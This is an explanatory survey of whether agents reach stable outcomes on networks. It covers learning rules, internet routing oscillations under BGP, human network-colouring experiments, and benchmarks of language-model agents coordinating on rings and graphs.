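The proof for exact equilibria relies on a game with unusual coincidences in its payoffs. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out that some rules always converge in games without such coincidences. One such rule is to pick a Nash equilibrium and move straight towards it. However, its first step requires computing the equilibrium, and no known method does that quickly for all games. They conjecture that if a rule always converges and each of its steps is easy to compute, there is also a fast way to compute Nash equilibria.

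### What no-regret learning guarantees

An agent's regret is the extra payoff per round that it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout, given what the others did. A no-regret algorithm drives this towards zero, or below it, over time, even if play never settles. Many simple rules have this property, including the "follow the regularized leader" family.

If every agent uses such an algorithm, the long-run frequencies of outcomes approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over whole outcomes in which no agent would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed action. A correlated equilibrium is stricter because an agent would not gain by switching even after learning which action the distribution assigns to it. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria but cannot guarantee Nash equilibria.

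The one-way ring of three contrarians shows how the long-run frequencies of play can differ from a Nash equilibrium. If the agents make best responses one at a time, they cycle through the six outcomes in which they do not all agree. In each outcome, two agents differ from the neighbour they watch and one matches. Each agent therefore earns 1 in two thirds of the outcomes and −1 in the rest, an average of 1/3. A fixed action would average zero against the same play, because the neighbour plays each action half the time. These frequencies form a correlated equilibrium, and all three agents earn more than their Nash equilibrium average of zero.

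No-regret learning guarantees more in zero-sum networks. *Exponential Convergence of Gradient Methods in Concave Network Zero-sum Games* (2020) proves that if each agent plays its own time-averaged probabilities, the result approaches a Nash equilibrium. To see why in pairwise games, suppose each of n agents has a regret of at most r. An agent's payoff is a sum over its links, so its best fixed action in hindsight is also its best response to its neighbours' average probabilities. That action would have earned at most r more than the agent actually earned. The agents' actual payoffs add up to zero, so their best-response payoffs add up to at most nr. Their payoffs at the average probabilities also add up to zero, so no agent could gain more than nr by deviating from them. With 100 agents and a regret of 0.001 each, no agent could gain more than 0.1.

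With standard algorithms, this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. *O(1/T) Time-Average Convergence in a Generalization of Multiagent Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that it shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/t, if agents take turns making gradient steps.

These averages can be a poor guide to what agents do at a given moment. Milionis and colleagues cite cases in which the averages converge while play itself cycles, diverges or is chaotic. The average may be enough for agents that share out electricity over a month, but it is not enough for robots that must avoid each other at every moment.

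### Deep learning agents

Larger systems often replace tables of Q-values with neural networks, which the convergence theorems do not cover. Experiments can still test whether such agents reach an equilibrium. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) trained a large population, froze everyone's behaviour and then retrained one agent from scratch to see whether it could do better. In some settings the retrained agent gained up to 20%, averaged over three tests with different randomly chosen agents. The population's behaviour had become stable, but it was not a Nash equilibrium. Finding no improvement in such a test is only weak evidence of equilibrium, since the retraining may have missed a better policy.

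The network also affects which behaviour these agents learn. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained agents to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. In a single round, each agent earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The number of neighbours and the average number of links between agents most influenced whether cooperation emerged. Letting agents choose their partners encouraged cooperation by narrowing the range of opponents they faced, whereas telling them who their opponent was made cooperation less likely to spread.

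## Has internet routing ever lacked a stable outcome?

Yes, in 2002 engineers documented routers within single networks that kept switching between routes because every combination of choices led at least one router to switch again. Conflicts between separately run networks can have the same effect in theory and in the laboratory, but there is weaker evidence that they have done so on the live internet.

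The internet joins tens of thousands of separately run networks, including those of internet providers, companies and universities. They find paths to each other using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), a set of rules for exchanging messages about routes. For each block of internet addresses, a network sends its neighbours a list of the networks along the path it uses. A neighbour can extend that path by adding itself to the front.

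Routers make these choices automatically. A router discards any path that already contains its own network, since that path would be a loop. It then picks the path with the highest "local preference", a number set by the operator, and breaks ties in favour of shorter paths. When its choice changes, it announces the change to its neighbours, and they choose again.

Each network is therefore an agent, its route is its action, and the route's rank is its payoff. An agent can only extend paths that its neighbours are using, so its available actions depend on theirs. This was not the case in most earlier examples. Each block of addresses is a separate game. Huston (2026), in *BGP Updates in 2025*, counts about 1.2 million blocks in IPv4, the older of the two address systems in use.

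### Three networks around a destination

Suppose networks 1, 2 and 3 are arranged clockwise around a destination, and each has a direct link to it. Each network's favourite path runs through its clockwise neighbour and that neighbour's direct link. Its second choice is its own direct link, and it rejects all longer paths.

Network 1 can use its favourite path only while network 2 goes direct, so network 1 goes direct exactly when network 2 does not. The same holds for the other two networks. This is the one-way ring of three contrarians, so no stable routing exists. *Neighbor-Specific BGP* (2009) traces a similar cycle in this kind of ring, known as a "bad gadget". The table shows what happens if the networks choose one at a time.

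| Step | Who chooses | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| 1 | 1 | Through 2 | Direct | Direct |
| 2 | 2 | Through 2 | Through 3 | Direct |
| 3 | 1 | Direct | Through 3 | Direct |
| 4 | 3 | Direct | Through 3 | Through 1 |
| 5 | 2 | Direct | Direct | Through 1 |
| 6 | 1 | Through 2 | Direct | Through 1 |
| 7 | 3 | Through 2 | Direct | Direct |

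Step 7 leaves the networks as they were after step 1, so the cycle repeats.

Four networks in such a ring have two stable routings. Networks 1 and 3 can go direct while 2 and 4 go through them, or the other way round. Two networks also have two stable routings, but *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) points out that the networks may never reach either if both start with their direct links and always choose at the same moment.

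### The stable paths problem

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, turned such examples into a general model. Each network has a ranked list of permitted paths to one destination. It can choose any permitted path that goes to a neighbour and then follows the path that neighbour is using. A routing is stable if every network uses the highest-ranked path it can choose, or has no path if none is available. Two paths can tie only if they leave through the same neighbour, and each neighbour uses only one path at a time, so a network never has two best choices. Griffin and colleagues note that a stable routing is a pure Nash equilibrium.

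Deciding whether a stable routing exists is NP-complete. The proof resembles the one for one-way public goods, but uses a bad gadget instead of the odd cycle to rule out any stable routing that leaves a condition unsatisfied.

Since an exact test is hard, Griffin and colleagues look for a pattern whose absence guarantees stability. They call it a dispute wheel. It consists of networks u₁, …, uₖ arranged in a circle, where each uᵢ has two kinds of path:

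- **Spoke:** a path Qᵢ from uᵢ to the destination.
- **Rim:** a path Rᵢ from uᵢ to the next network in the circle, uᵢ₊₁.

Each network permits both its own spoke and the path along the rim to the next network and then down that network's spoke. It ranks the second path at least as high as the first. In the ring of three, the spokes are the direct links and the rim is made up of the links between neighbours.

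If there is no dispute wheel, a stable routing exists, and we can find it by settling networks outwards from the destination. At each stage, we consider only paths that agree with the choices already made, and we settle a network whose favourite among these paths goes straight to a settled neighbour. We get stuck only if every unsettled network next to the settled ones prefers a path that first passes through other unsettled networks. That path enters the settled part from some other network, which also prefers to go through unsettled networks. Following these preferences eventually leads back to a network we have already visited, so the paths form a dispute wheel, which we assumed does not exist.

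The same procedure shows that the stable routing is unique. Each network settles on the path it ranks highest among all those that could still arise, so it must use that path in every stable routing. Griffin and colleagues also prove that the networks reach this routing in any order of events, as long as they eventually process every message. The guarantee still holds when links break, because removing paths cannot create a wheel.

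Choosing the shortest path is always safe. More generally, suppose every link has a positive cost and no network prefers a path with a higher total cost. If c is the cost of a path, a dispute wheel would require

c(Rᵢ) + c(Qᵢ₊₁) ≤ c(Qᵢ) for every i.

When we add these inequalities around the circle, the spoke costs cancel and leave a total rim cost of zero or less, which is impossible when all costs are positive. Some rankings that do not follow any such costs also avoid dispute wheels.

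A dispute wheel does not always prevent a stable routing. The ring of four has a wheel but also two stable routings. Another of the paper's examples has exactly one stable routing, but the networks can keep switching routes without reaching it. In a third, the networks are stable only because one of them has a direct link that it prefers to every other route. If that link fails, no stable routing remains.

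*On the Stable Paths Problem* (2010) proves that a fractional version of the problem always has a solution, much as mixed equilibria always exist. In the ring of three, each network could send half its traffic directly and half through its neighbour. Standard BGP does not support such a split, because a router announces only one best path for each block of addresses.

### How commercial relations keep routing stable

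Gao and Rexford found a way to guarantee stability without anyone having to know all the rankings. Their guarantee relies on two kinds of commercial relation. A customer pays a provider for access to the rest of the internet, while two peers carry traffic between their respective customers for free. There are three conditions:

- **No loops:** no network is its own provider, directly or through other providers.
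- **Preference:** a network prefers any route through a customer to any route through a peer or provider.
- **Export:** a network tells its customers about all its routes, but tells its peers and providers only about routes to itself and its customers.

Each condition rules out a different way the ring of three can form. The networks in each row of this table break one condition and meet the other two.

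| Broken condition | Relations among the three | Destination is their | Why the ring can form |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | 2 is a customer of 1, 3 of 2, and 1 of 3 | Customer | All routes are customer routes, so each network can rank them as it likes |
| Preference | All are peers | Customer | Each prefers a route through a peer to its own customer route |
| Export | All are peers | Provider | Each offers its peers a route through its provider |

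Restoring the missing condition breaks the ring. In the first row, for example, suppose network 1 becomes network 3's peer instead of its customer. Network 3 must then prefer its direct link to a route through network 1. Network 2 routes through network 3, network 1 uses its direct link, and no network would get a route it prefers by switching.

The general proof settles the networks' routes in two phases. In the first, customers choose before their providers, which is possible because the customer-provider links form no loops. Each network that has a customer route picks its best one, and the preference condition ensures that no later offer from a peer or provider will change that choice. In the second phase, providers choose before their customers, and the remaining networks pick from the routes their providers and peers offer. The export condition ensures that peers offer only routes settled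 in the first phase, so two peers cannot keep reacting to each other.

Gao and Rexford argue that networks have a financial reason to prefer customer routes, because they do not have to pay customers to carry traffic. The conditions also let a network rank its customer routes in any order. Checking for loops requires only a list of who buys from whom, and takes time proportional to the number of networks and links. Checking the rankings themselves for stability would be NP-complete, and many operators keep their rankings private.

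### Observed oscillations inside single networks

The confirmed cases arose among routers in the same network. *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) Persistent Route Oscillation Condition* (McPherson, Gill and colleagues, 2002) describes two types of endless switching between routes and the configurations that cause them. In large networks, routers often send their routes to a "route reflector", which passes on only the one it selects as best, so reflectors may not receive all the available routes.

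Routing can become unstable when a neighbouring network connects at several points and uses a number called the multi-exit discriminator (MED) to indicate which connection should carry its incoming traffic. Routes with lower MEDs are preferred, but routers usually compare MEDs only between routes from the same neighbour. Otherwise, they choose the closest exit within their own network. One example from McPherson and colleagues has two reflectors and three routes.

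| Route | Neighbouring network | MED | Distance from reflector 1 | Distance from reflector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| B | Y | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | Y | 0 | 13 | 12 |

Reflector 1 always has A and B, but receives C only when reflector 2 uses it. Without C, reflector 1 picks B, which is closer than A. With C, it eliminates B because C has a lower MED, then picks A, which is closer than C.

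Reflector 2 always has route C, and it also receives whichever of routes A and B reflector 1 is using. If reflector 1 is using B, reflector 2 picks C for its lower MED. If reflector 1 is using A, the MEDs of A and C are not comparable, so reflector 2 picks the closer route, A, and stops advertising C.

Reflector 2 therefore uses C exactly when reflector 1 uses B, but reflector 1 uses B exactly when reflector 2 does not use C. This is matching pennies, so the two reflectors never settle. McPherson and colleagues recommend making the distance between groups of routers larger than the distances within them. If the distance between the reflectors were 20 instead of 1, reflector 2 would always use C and reflector 1 would settle on A.

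The example is simplified, but operators did encounter the problem. On an operators' mailing list, someone whose routing table was changing about 1,000 times a minute suspected this cause. McPherson (2002), replying in *Survey on IBGP persistent route oscillation problem*, knew of "more than a few" cases and expected that others would find the problem if they looked.

### Conflicts between networks

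Gao and Rexford wrote in 2001 that divergence between networks had not yet occurred, and suggested that ordinary commercial practice might explain why. Griffin and colleagues wrote more cautiously that nobody knew whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability observed so far.

Networks sometimes have reasons to break the conditions. *Neighbor-Specific BGP* points out that a provider may want to offer different routes to different neighbours, or prefer a route through a peer or provider. Customers can also ask a provider to give their routes a lower preference, which is useful for backup links but can violate the preference condition.

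Griffin and Huston (2005), in *BGP Wedgies*, describe configurations with several stable routings, only one of which the operators intended. Suppose a customer has a main provider, M, and a backup provider, B, and asks B to use their link only as a last resort. B buys access from a larger provider, L, which is a peer of M. In the intended routing, B reaches the customer through L and M. If the main link fails, B uses the backup link and L reaches the customer through B. When the main link is repaired, L keeps routing through B because it prefers routes through its own customers, such as B. B cannot go back to routing through L, because L's path now runs through B, so the backup link stays in use. Griffin (2018), in *BGP Wedgies, and how to avoid them*, says that operators must restore the intended routing by hand, and that in the worst case no single group of them knows enough to find the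 problem.

Requests for lower preference can also remove every stable routing. *BGP Vortex* (Stöger, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed that three legitimate messages can set off endless switching among three networks by lowering their preference for certain routes and stopping chosen networks from receiving others. A follow-up article, *BGP Vortex* (Stöger, 2026), reports that 21 of the 30 largest networks support both kinds of request. If an attacker triggered every such cycle at once, the typical network would receive an estimated 5,200 to 32,000 messages a second, compared with 2.3 normally. In a small laboratory network, a single cycle caused outages of about 37 seconds. These results establish that the internet is vulnerable, but neither article reports an attack or accident on the live internet.

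Real routing software also oscillates when researchers deliberately set up the ring of three. *Making BGP-4 More Efficient and Oscillation-Free* (Nickel, Rieger and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a widely used BGP program kept switching routes even after the destination had stopped sending new announcements. A modified version settled. It chose which route to announce by a fixed order based on path length, so an operator's own preferences no longer affected the announcements its neighbours received. The experiment included no actual traffic, so it did not test the effects of announcing one route while using another.

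Recent measurements show that most internet routes are stable and a few are not. Huston found that fewer than 5% of the unstable address blocks accounted for half of all IPv4 updates in December 2025, and that some blocks remained unstable for weeks. He thinks much of the instability probably comes from networks with conflicting preferences. Routers typically wait 27 to 30 seconds between announcements, so even an endless cycle would produce only about two updates a minute on each connection.

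In *Noisy Neighbours*, Jaw, Krenc and colleagues (2025) analysed 83 billion updates from December 2021 and December 2024. More than half of the updates came from 0.44% of the connections they monitored. Some updates alternated rapidly between a few paths, as they would in an unstable ring. Others repeated the same route, which suggests faulty software or another technical problem rather than a change in the network's choice of route. Jaw and colleagues did not identify the causes, which are rarely clear from updates alone because a failing link or router can produce the same pattern as a conflict over routes. Telling these apart requires knowing how the networks involved rank their paths, which operators seldom publish in full.

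## What happens when people or language models play on networks?

The same change to a network's links can help people reach a stable outcome faster in one task and slow them down in another. The evidence on language models is newer and less consistent.

Experiments in which people or models keep revising their actions test convergence, meaning whether the group reaches a stable outcome when one exists. Experiments in which language models exchange messages and then each give one final answer test only how well the models perform a task. None of these experiments compares a network that has a pure equilibrium with one that has none, so none tests whether the network determines if a stable outcome exists.

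### Colouring networks with people

*An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* (Kearns, Suri and Montfort, 2006) recruited 55 students and placed 38 at a time on a network. Each student controlled one agent, could change its colour at any moment, and wanted a colour that none of its neighbours had. The group had the fewest colours that made this possible for everyone, which was two on networks built from a ring and three or four on networks grown by preferential attachment, in which new agents tend to link to agents who already have many links. In one session, everyone earned $5 if no neighbours anywhere on the network shared a colour after five minutes. In the other, a student earned $5 if none of their own agent's neighbours shared its colour.

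The students solved 31 of 38 runs, half of them within 44 seconds. The last column of the table shows how many colour changes a simple program needed. The program repeatedly picked a random agent with a conflict and gave it a colour that no neighbour had, or a random colour if its neighbours had all the colours.

| Network | Average distance between agents | Runs solved | Students' mean time | Program's colour changes |
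|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.8 links | 5 of 6 | 144 s | 378 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 5.6 | 7 of 7 | 121 s | 687 |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 3.3 | 6 of 6 | 66 s | 8,265 |
| Ring with two highly connected leaders | 2.3 | 7 of 7 | 41 s | 8,797 |
| Preferential attachment, 2 links per new agent | 2.6 | 2 of 6 | 220 s | 1,744 |
| Preferential attachment, 3 links per new agent | 2.1 | 4 of 6 | 155 s | 4,703 |

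On the ring, students in different places may start on opposite alternating patterns. Where the patterns meet, two neighbours have the same colour. Each matches one neighbour and differs from the other, so neither gains by switching. If one switches anyway, the conflict moves one place along the ring, and it disappears only when it meets another conflict. Extra links shorten the distance conflicts must travel, which is how Kearns and colleagues explain the faster times. A ring with a few separated conflicts is already a pure equilibrium, so the experiment tests whether people can leave a poor equilibrium for one without conflicts.

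The students seem to have known that they sometimes had to make things worse first. On 181 occasions, a student who had no conflicts created one, not counting switches made within two seconds of becoming conflict-free. Many said they did this to get the group out of a stalemate.

The poor results for preferential attachment depend heavily on what the students could see. They failed all four of the twelve runs in which they saw the colours of the whole network, and solved six of the other eight. Without those four failures, the mean times fall to about 180 and 82 seconds, and the lower figure is within the range for the ring-based networks. On the ring-based networks, students were faster when they saw the whole network. With only one or two runs for each combination of network, view and payment, the experiment is better evidence about the ring family than about the difference between the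 two families.

### The same links help one task and hinder another

Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, had the same 36 students play each of 18 networks twice, once as a colouring task and once as a consensus task, in which everyone had to choose the same colour out of nine. Each student earned $2 if all 36 succeeded within three minutes. The network designs began with six groups of six people. Every member of a group was linked to every other member, and five single links joined the groups in a chain. The researchers then moved some of the links inside groups to random places, keeping the total number of links the same.

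The students solved all 18 colouring runs and 17 of the 18 consensus runs. Moving more links made consensus faster and colouring slower, and both differences were statistically significant.

The groups of six are cohesive sets because every member has five links inside the group and at most two outside. If each group has agreed on its own colour, any student who switched would match fewer neighbours, so the disagreement is a strict equilibrium. In the consensus runs on networks with few moved links, students quickly narrowed nine colours to two or three, then groups competed over the remaining colours for most of the time. The only failure was on a network with no moved links. Nearly everyone had chosen blue, but one group held out for orange. By the time that group gave in, orange had spread to others, and it was in the majority near the end.

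The groups make the colouring task easier. Six people who can all see each other can divide six colours among themselves, so colours can then clash only on the five links between groups.

In the 2006 experiment, by contrast, random links made colouring faster. The two results are compatible, because the 2006 experiment added links to a ring, while the 2010 experiment removed links from close-knit groups. The slower colouring in 2010 could also come partly from having fewer colours to choose from. A group of six people who are all linked to each other needs six colours, but a network may need fewer once such groups are broken up, and Judd and colleagues always supplied the minimum.

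Simulated agents who revised at random times and chose the colour with the fewest conflicts showed the same reversal between the tasks, so it does not depend on anything specific to people. In colouring, some students consistently influenced their neighbours' choices more than others did, even though students moved to a new random position in every run. The number of neighbours a student had was only weakly related to this influence in consensus (a correlation of 0.21) and had no clear relation to it in colouring. Students who often changed colour had less influence in both tasks.

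### Bots that make occasional mistakes

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, tested whether a little randomness helps people colour a network. They recruited 4,000 people online for 230 sessions. Each session used a new preferential-attachment network of 20 agents, with three colours to choose from. In most sessions, three of the 20 agents were bots. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose a colour at random with a fixed probability, and otherwise chose the colour least common among its neighbours.

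People without bots solved 20 of 30 sessions, with a median time of 232 seconds. The experiment's supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, gives the results for every type of bot. Each cell shows the number of sessions solved out of 20 and the median time, where 300 seconds means the session ran out of time.

| Bots' position | No randomness | 10% random | 30% random |
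|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 12, 171 s | 17, 103 s | 10, 298 s |
| Fewest neighbours | 10, 267 s | 13, 159 s | 14, 71 s |
| Random | 9, 300 s | 11, 269 s | 10, 297 s |

In nine comparisons, only well-connected bots with 10% randomness did significantly better than people alone. The P-value was 0.015, but a standard correction for nine tests requires about 0.006. The P-value falls to 0.005 when the analysis accounts for how many valid colourings each network has. The case for the bots therefore depends partly on evidence about how they helped.

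Groups often got stuck when each person already had a colour that was least common among their neighbours, but some neighbours still matched. If people want to match as few neighbours as possible, this is a pure equilibrium, though not the one they were looking for. Well-connected bots without randomness reduced the number of conflicts but made the unresolvable ones last longer. With 30% randomness, the bots shortened the unresolvable conflicts but caused more conflicts overall. With 10%, they reduced both the number of conflicts and the duration of unresolvable ones, including between people who had no link to a bot. This resembles log-linear learning, in which some noise lets agents leave an equilibrium but too much stops them from staying at a good one.

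For comparison, Shirado and Christakis fixed the colours of three well-connected agents in advance to fit a known solution. People then solved 18 of 20 sessions. This was not significantly different from their success with the 10% bots, even though those bots knew only their neighbours' colours.

All the networks came from the same random process, so the experiment does not compare network types. Their number of valid colourings ranged from 6 to 13,824. People solved a network more often when it had more valid colourings, and the well-connected 10% bots helped most when it had few. In another 20 sessions, people knew which neighbours were bots. These sessions took longer, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

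### Games in which the network made little difference

The network does not always visibly affect how people behave. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had 24 people at a time contribute to a public good that benefited their neighbours. Average contributions did not differ significantly across five networks, which ranged from separate groups to a random network. Earlier theory had suggested that people would contribute more in close-knit groups, because those who cooperate only if others do would meet each other more often.

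*Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) studied the Stag Hunt, a game with two pure equilibria, one that pays everyone more but is risky and one that is safe but pays less. Simulations had predicted that people would reach the better equilibrium more often on a clustered network than on a random one, but this did not happen in the experiment. The simulated agents always played a best response to their neighbours' last actions, while people did not always do so. When the simulated agents were given the rule that people actually followed, the simulations matched the experiment. A prediction about a network's effect can therefore fail because it assumes the wrong rule for how people revise their actions.

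Who hears from whom can also matter, separately from who affects whom. In *Does communication help people coordinate?*, 20 people tried to reach consensus while seeing only their neighbours' choices. Letting them message everyone made success more likely, but letting them message only their neighbours did not.

### Two colours on an odd ring

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) placed copies of a language model on rings of 3, 5 and 11 agents. In each round, all agents simultaneously chose one of two colours. Each agent could see its own and its neighbours' earlier colours, and a private note it had written in the previous round. The instructions were to find a colouring in which no neighbours match. This is impossible with two colours on a ring with an odd number of agents, where the best possible outcome has one pair of matching neighbours.

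Parsaee and colleagues describe a task in which agents who simply avoid their neighbours' colours switch back and forth forever. The agents cycle because they all switch at once, not because they are on a ring. Stable outcomes exist because influence is mutual, as they do for three contrarians on a triangle. Any colouring in which no agent matches both neighbours is a pure equilibrium. The rings of 3 and 5 have 6 and 10 of these, all with one conflict. The ring of 11 has 198, of which 22 have one conflict and the rest have three or five. If all 11 agents started on the same colour and revised one at a time, they would stop after at most five improving switches.

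The benchmark therefore tests whether agents converge under synchronous updating, and in particular whether identical agents can come to act differently from one another. This problem arises in distributed computing, where there may be no coordinator to decide which machine acts next.

The table shows how close the groups came to the best outcome, averaged over 15 rounds and five runs. A score of 100 means one conflict in every round, and 0 means no improvement on the starting colours.

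| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 72.5 | 57.5 | 69.9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Simple program that updates with probability 0.3 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 83.2 |
| Random baseline | 68.8 | 54.4 | 50.0 |

The o3 agents broke out of the cycle, but the GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and o3-mini agents did not. A program whose agents each update with probability 0.3 came closer to the optimum than o3 on every ring. Its random timing sometimes lets agents move while their neighbours stay put. After some rounds of switching together, several o3 agents came up with a similar approach and wrote themselves notes to wait a turn before changing colour. When Parsaee and colleagues gave such notes to o3-mini agents on the ring of 3, the agents escaped the cycle in two of three trials.

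A second measure, stability, is how rarely the number of conflicts increases from one round to the next. The o3 agents scored 98.7% on the ring of 3, 100% on the ring of 5 and 99% on the ring of 11, better than the simple program each time. However, GPT-4.1 Nano scored as high as o3 on the ring of 3 while making almost no progress. If three agents start with the same choice and all switch together every round, there are always three conflicts, so the number never rises. High stability is therefore evidence that the agents have settled only when the number of conflicts is also low.

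Parsaee and colleagues also tried GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the ring of 3 for 20 rounds, and all of them reached one conflict. This is a weak test, because a random colouring of three agents has exactly one conflict three times out of four. The GPT-5.1 agents' method was more informative. One agent proposed that when all colours match, the agent with the smallest identity number should switch and the others should stay. That rule orders the agents, and it would also work on larger rings if agents applied it among neighbours. These models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

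### Language models that talk before they choose

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTSNET*, let language models exchange written messages with their neighbours for a fixed number of rounds and then asked each agent for one answer. They tested ten models on 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents, split equally between small-world networks (mostly local links with a few shortcuts), scale-free networks (a few agents with many links) and Delaunay networks (links between nearby points on a map). The table shows how often five of the models succeeded at three of the five tasks. In leader election, exactly one agent must say it is the leader.

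| Model | Colouring | Consensus | Leader election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 99% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 69% | 19% |

Colouring was much harder for the models than consensus, although they had an easier version of it than the people did. There was always one more colour than the largest number of neighbours any agent had, so every agent could find a free colour whatever its neighbours chose, and agents who chose in turn could not have got stuck. The consensus results may overstate how well the agents coordinate, since copies of one model can agree on 0 or 1 just by sharing a default, whereas a shared default makes colouring harder.

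Groups succeeded less often as networks grew. Grötschla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of up to 100 agents, and at that size it almost never succeeded. Part of this decline comes from the scoring, because one wrong answer makes the whole group fail. If each agent independently had a 97% chance of answering correctly, a group of 16 would succeed 61% of the time and a group of 100 only 5% of the time. Agents also failed to coordinate. In the message records, some groups agreed on a method too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a method without telling their neighbours. The main results combine the three network families, so they show the effect of size but not of the pattern of links.

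In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) kept the model and tasks fixed and changed the links between agents. These are their results for 100 agents.

| Network | Rounds of messages | Colouring score | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 15 | 98% | Failed |
| Scale-free | 11 | 97% | Failed |
| Delaunay | 19 | 81% | Failed |
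| Everyone linked | 3 | Not reported | Succeeded |

Consensus is all-or-nothing in this table, unlike colouring. Orogat and colleagues found that only the fully linked network reached consensus reliably, and conclude that agents on sparse networks form clusters that cannot merge. Sparse links do slow agreement, but the agents had enough rounds for a message to cross the network and come back. They would have agreed on any of these networks if all of them had passed on and adopted the value chosen by the alphabetically first agent, so they failed because of how they used the rounds.

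The result also conflicts with AgentsNet, in which several models reached near-perfect consensus on small networks from the same three families. Differences in the model or the instructions could explain the conflict, and Orogat and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Their experiment shows that the links can matter a great deal for a particular model, but it doesn't show that sparse networks prevent consensus among language models in general.

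Different instructions can lead to very different results on the same networks. In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 15 networks of 16 agents and varied how much of a standard algorithm they gave the agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in eight of nine settings when it was given the algorithm's helper steps, in words or as code, without the overall procedure. In colouring with a spare colour, this reduced the typical number of conflicts from about 2.5 to 0.6. One helper step was to choose at random among the colours still available, so the guidance included some of the randomness that the LoopBench agents lacked.

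More guidance did not always reduce errors. In a task where agents had to form pairs, Gemini agents given the full procedure made more errors than those given no guidance. Guidance helped a small Llama model but made little difference to a small Qwen model. An ordinary program running the same algorithm solved every instance of the easier tasks, so the language models' errors on those tasks came from how they carried out the algorithm, not from the networks.

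### Searching on eight networks

He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, varied the network while keeping the number of links constant. Sixteen copies of the model gpt-oss-120b searched a grid for the point with the highest payoff, 100. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose a point and saw its three neighbours' choices and payoffs. The eight networks came from Winter Mason and Duncan Watts's 2012 experiment with people, and the average distance between agents ranged from 2.2 to 3.9 links. The researchers ran 60 games on each network with each version of the instructions.

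With the standard instructions, the network had no significant effect. The agents started at the centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 cases, so at first they had nothing new to learn from their neighbours. He and colleagues then added one sentence telling agents to pick their first point at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.4 points. The network also began to matter, with each extra link in the average distance between agents lowering the group's payoff by about 1.4 points. The best and worst networks still differed by less than 3 points.

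People in the 2012 experiment also did better on networks with shorter distances. The estimated effect was larger than for the language models, although the people and the models searched different grids. The effect for people is statistically significant if we treat the 232 games separately (P = 0.010) but not if we compare only the averages for the eight networks (P = 0.082). People copied a neighbour's position 54% of the time, compared with 86% for the language models that started at random. The models soon gathered in one part of the grid, and by the last round the network no longer affected their payoffs.

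An agent's payoff here depends only on the point it chooses, and its neighbours only provide information, so this is a test of task performance rather than of a game on a network. On all eight networks, it is an equilibrium for every agent to choose the highest point, so the links can affect only how soon the agents find that point.
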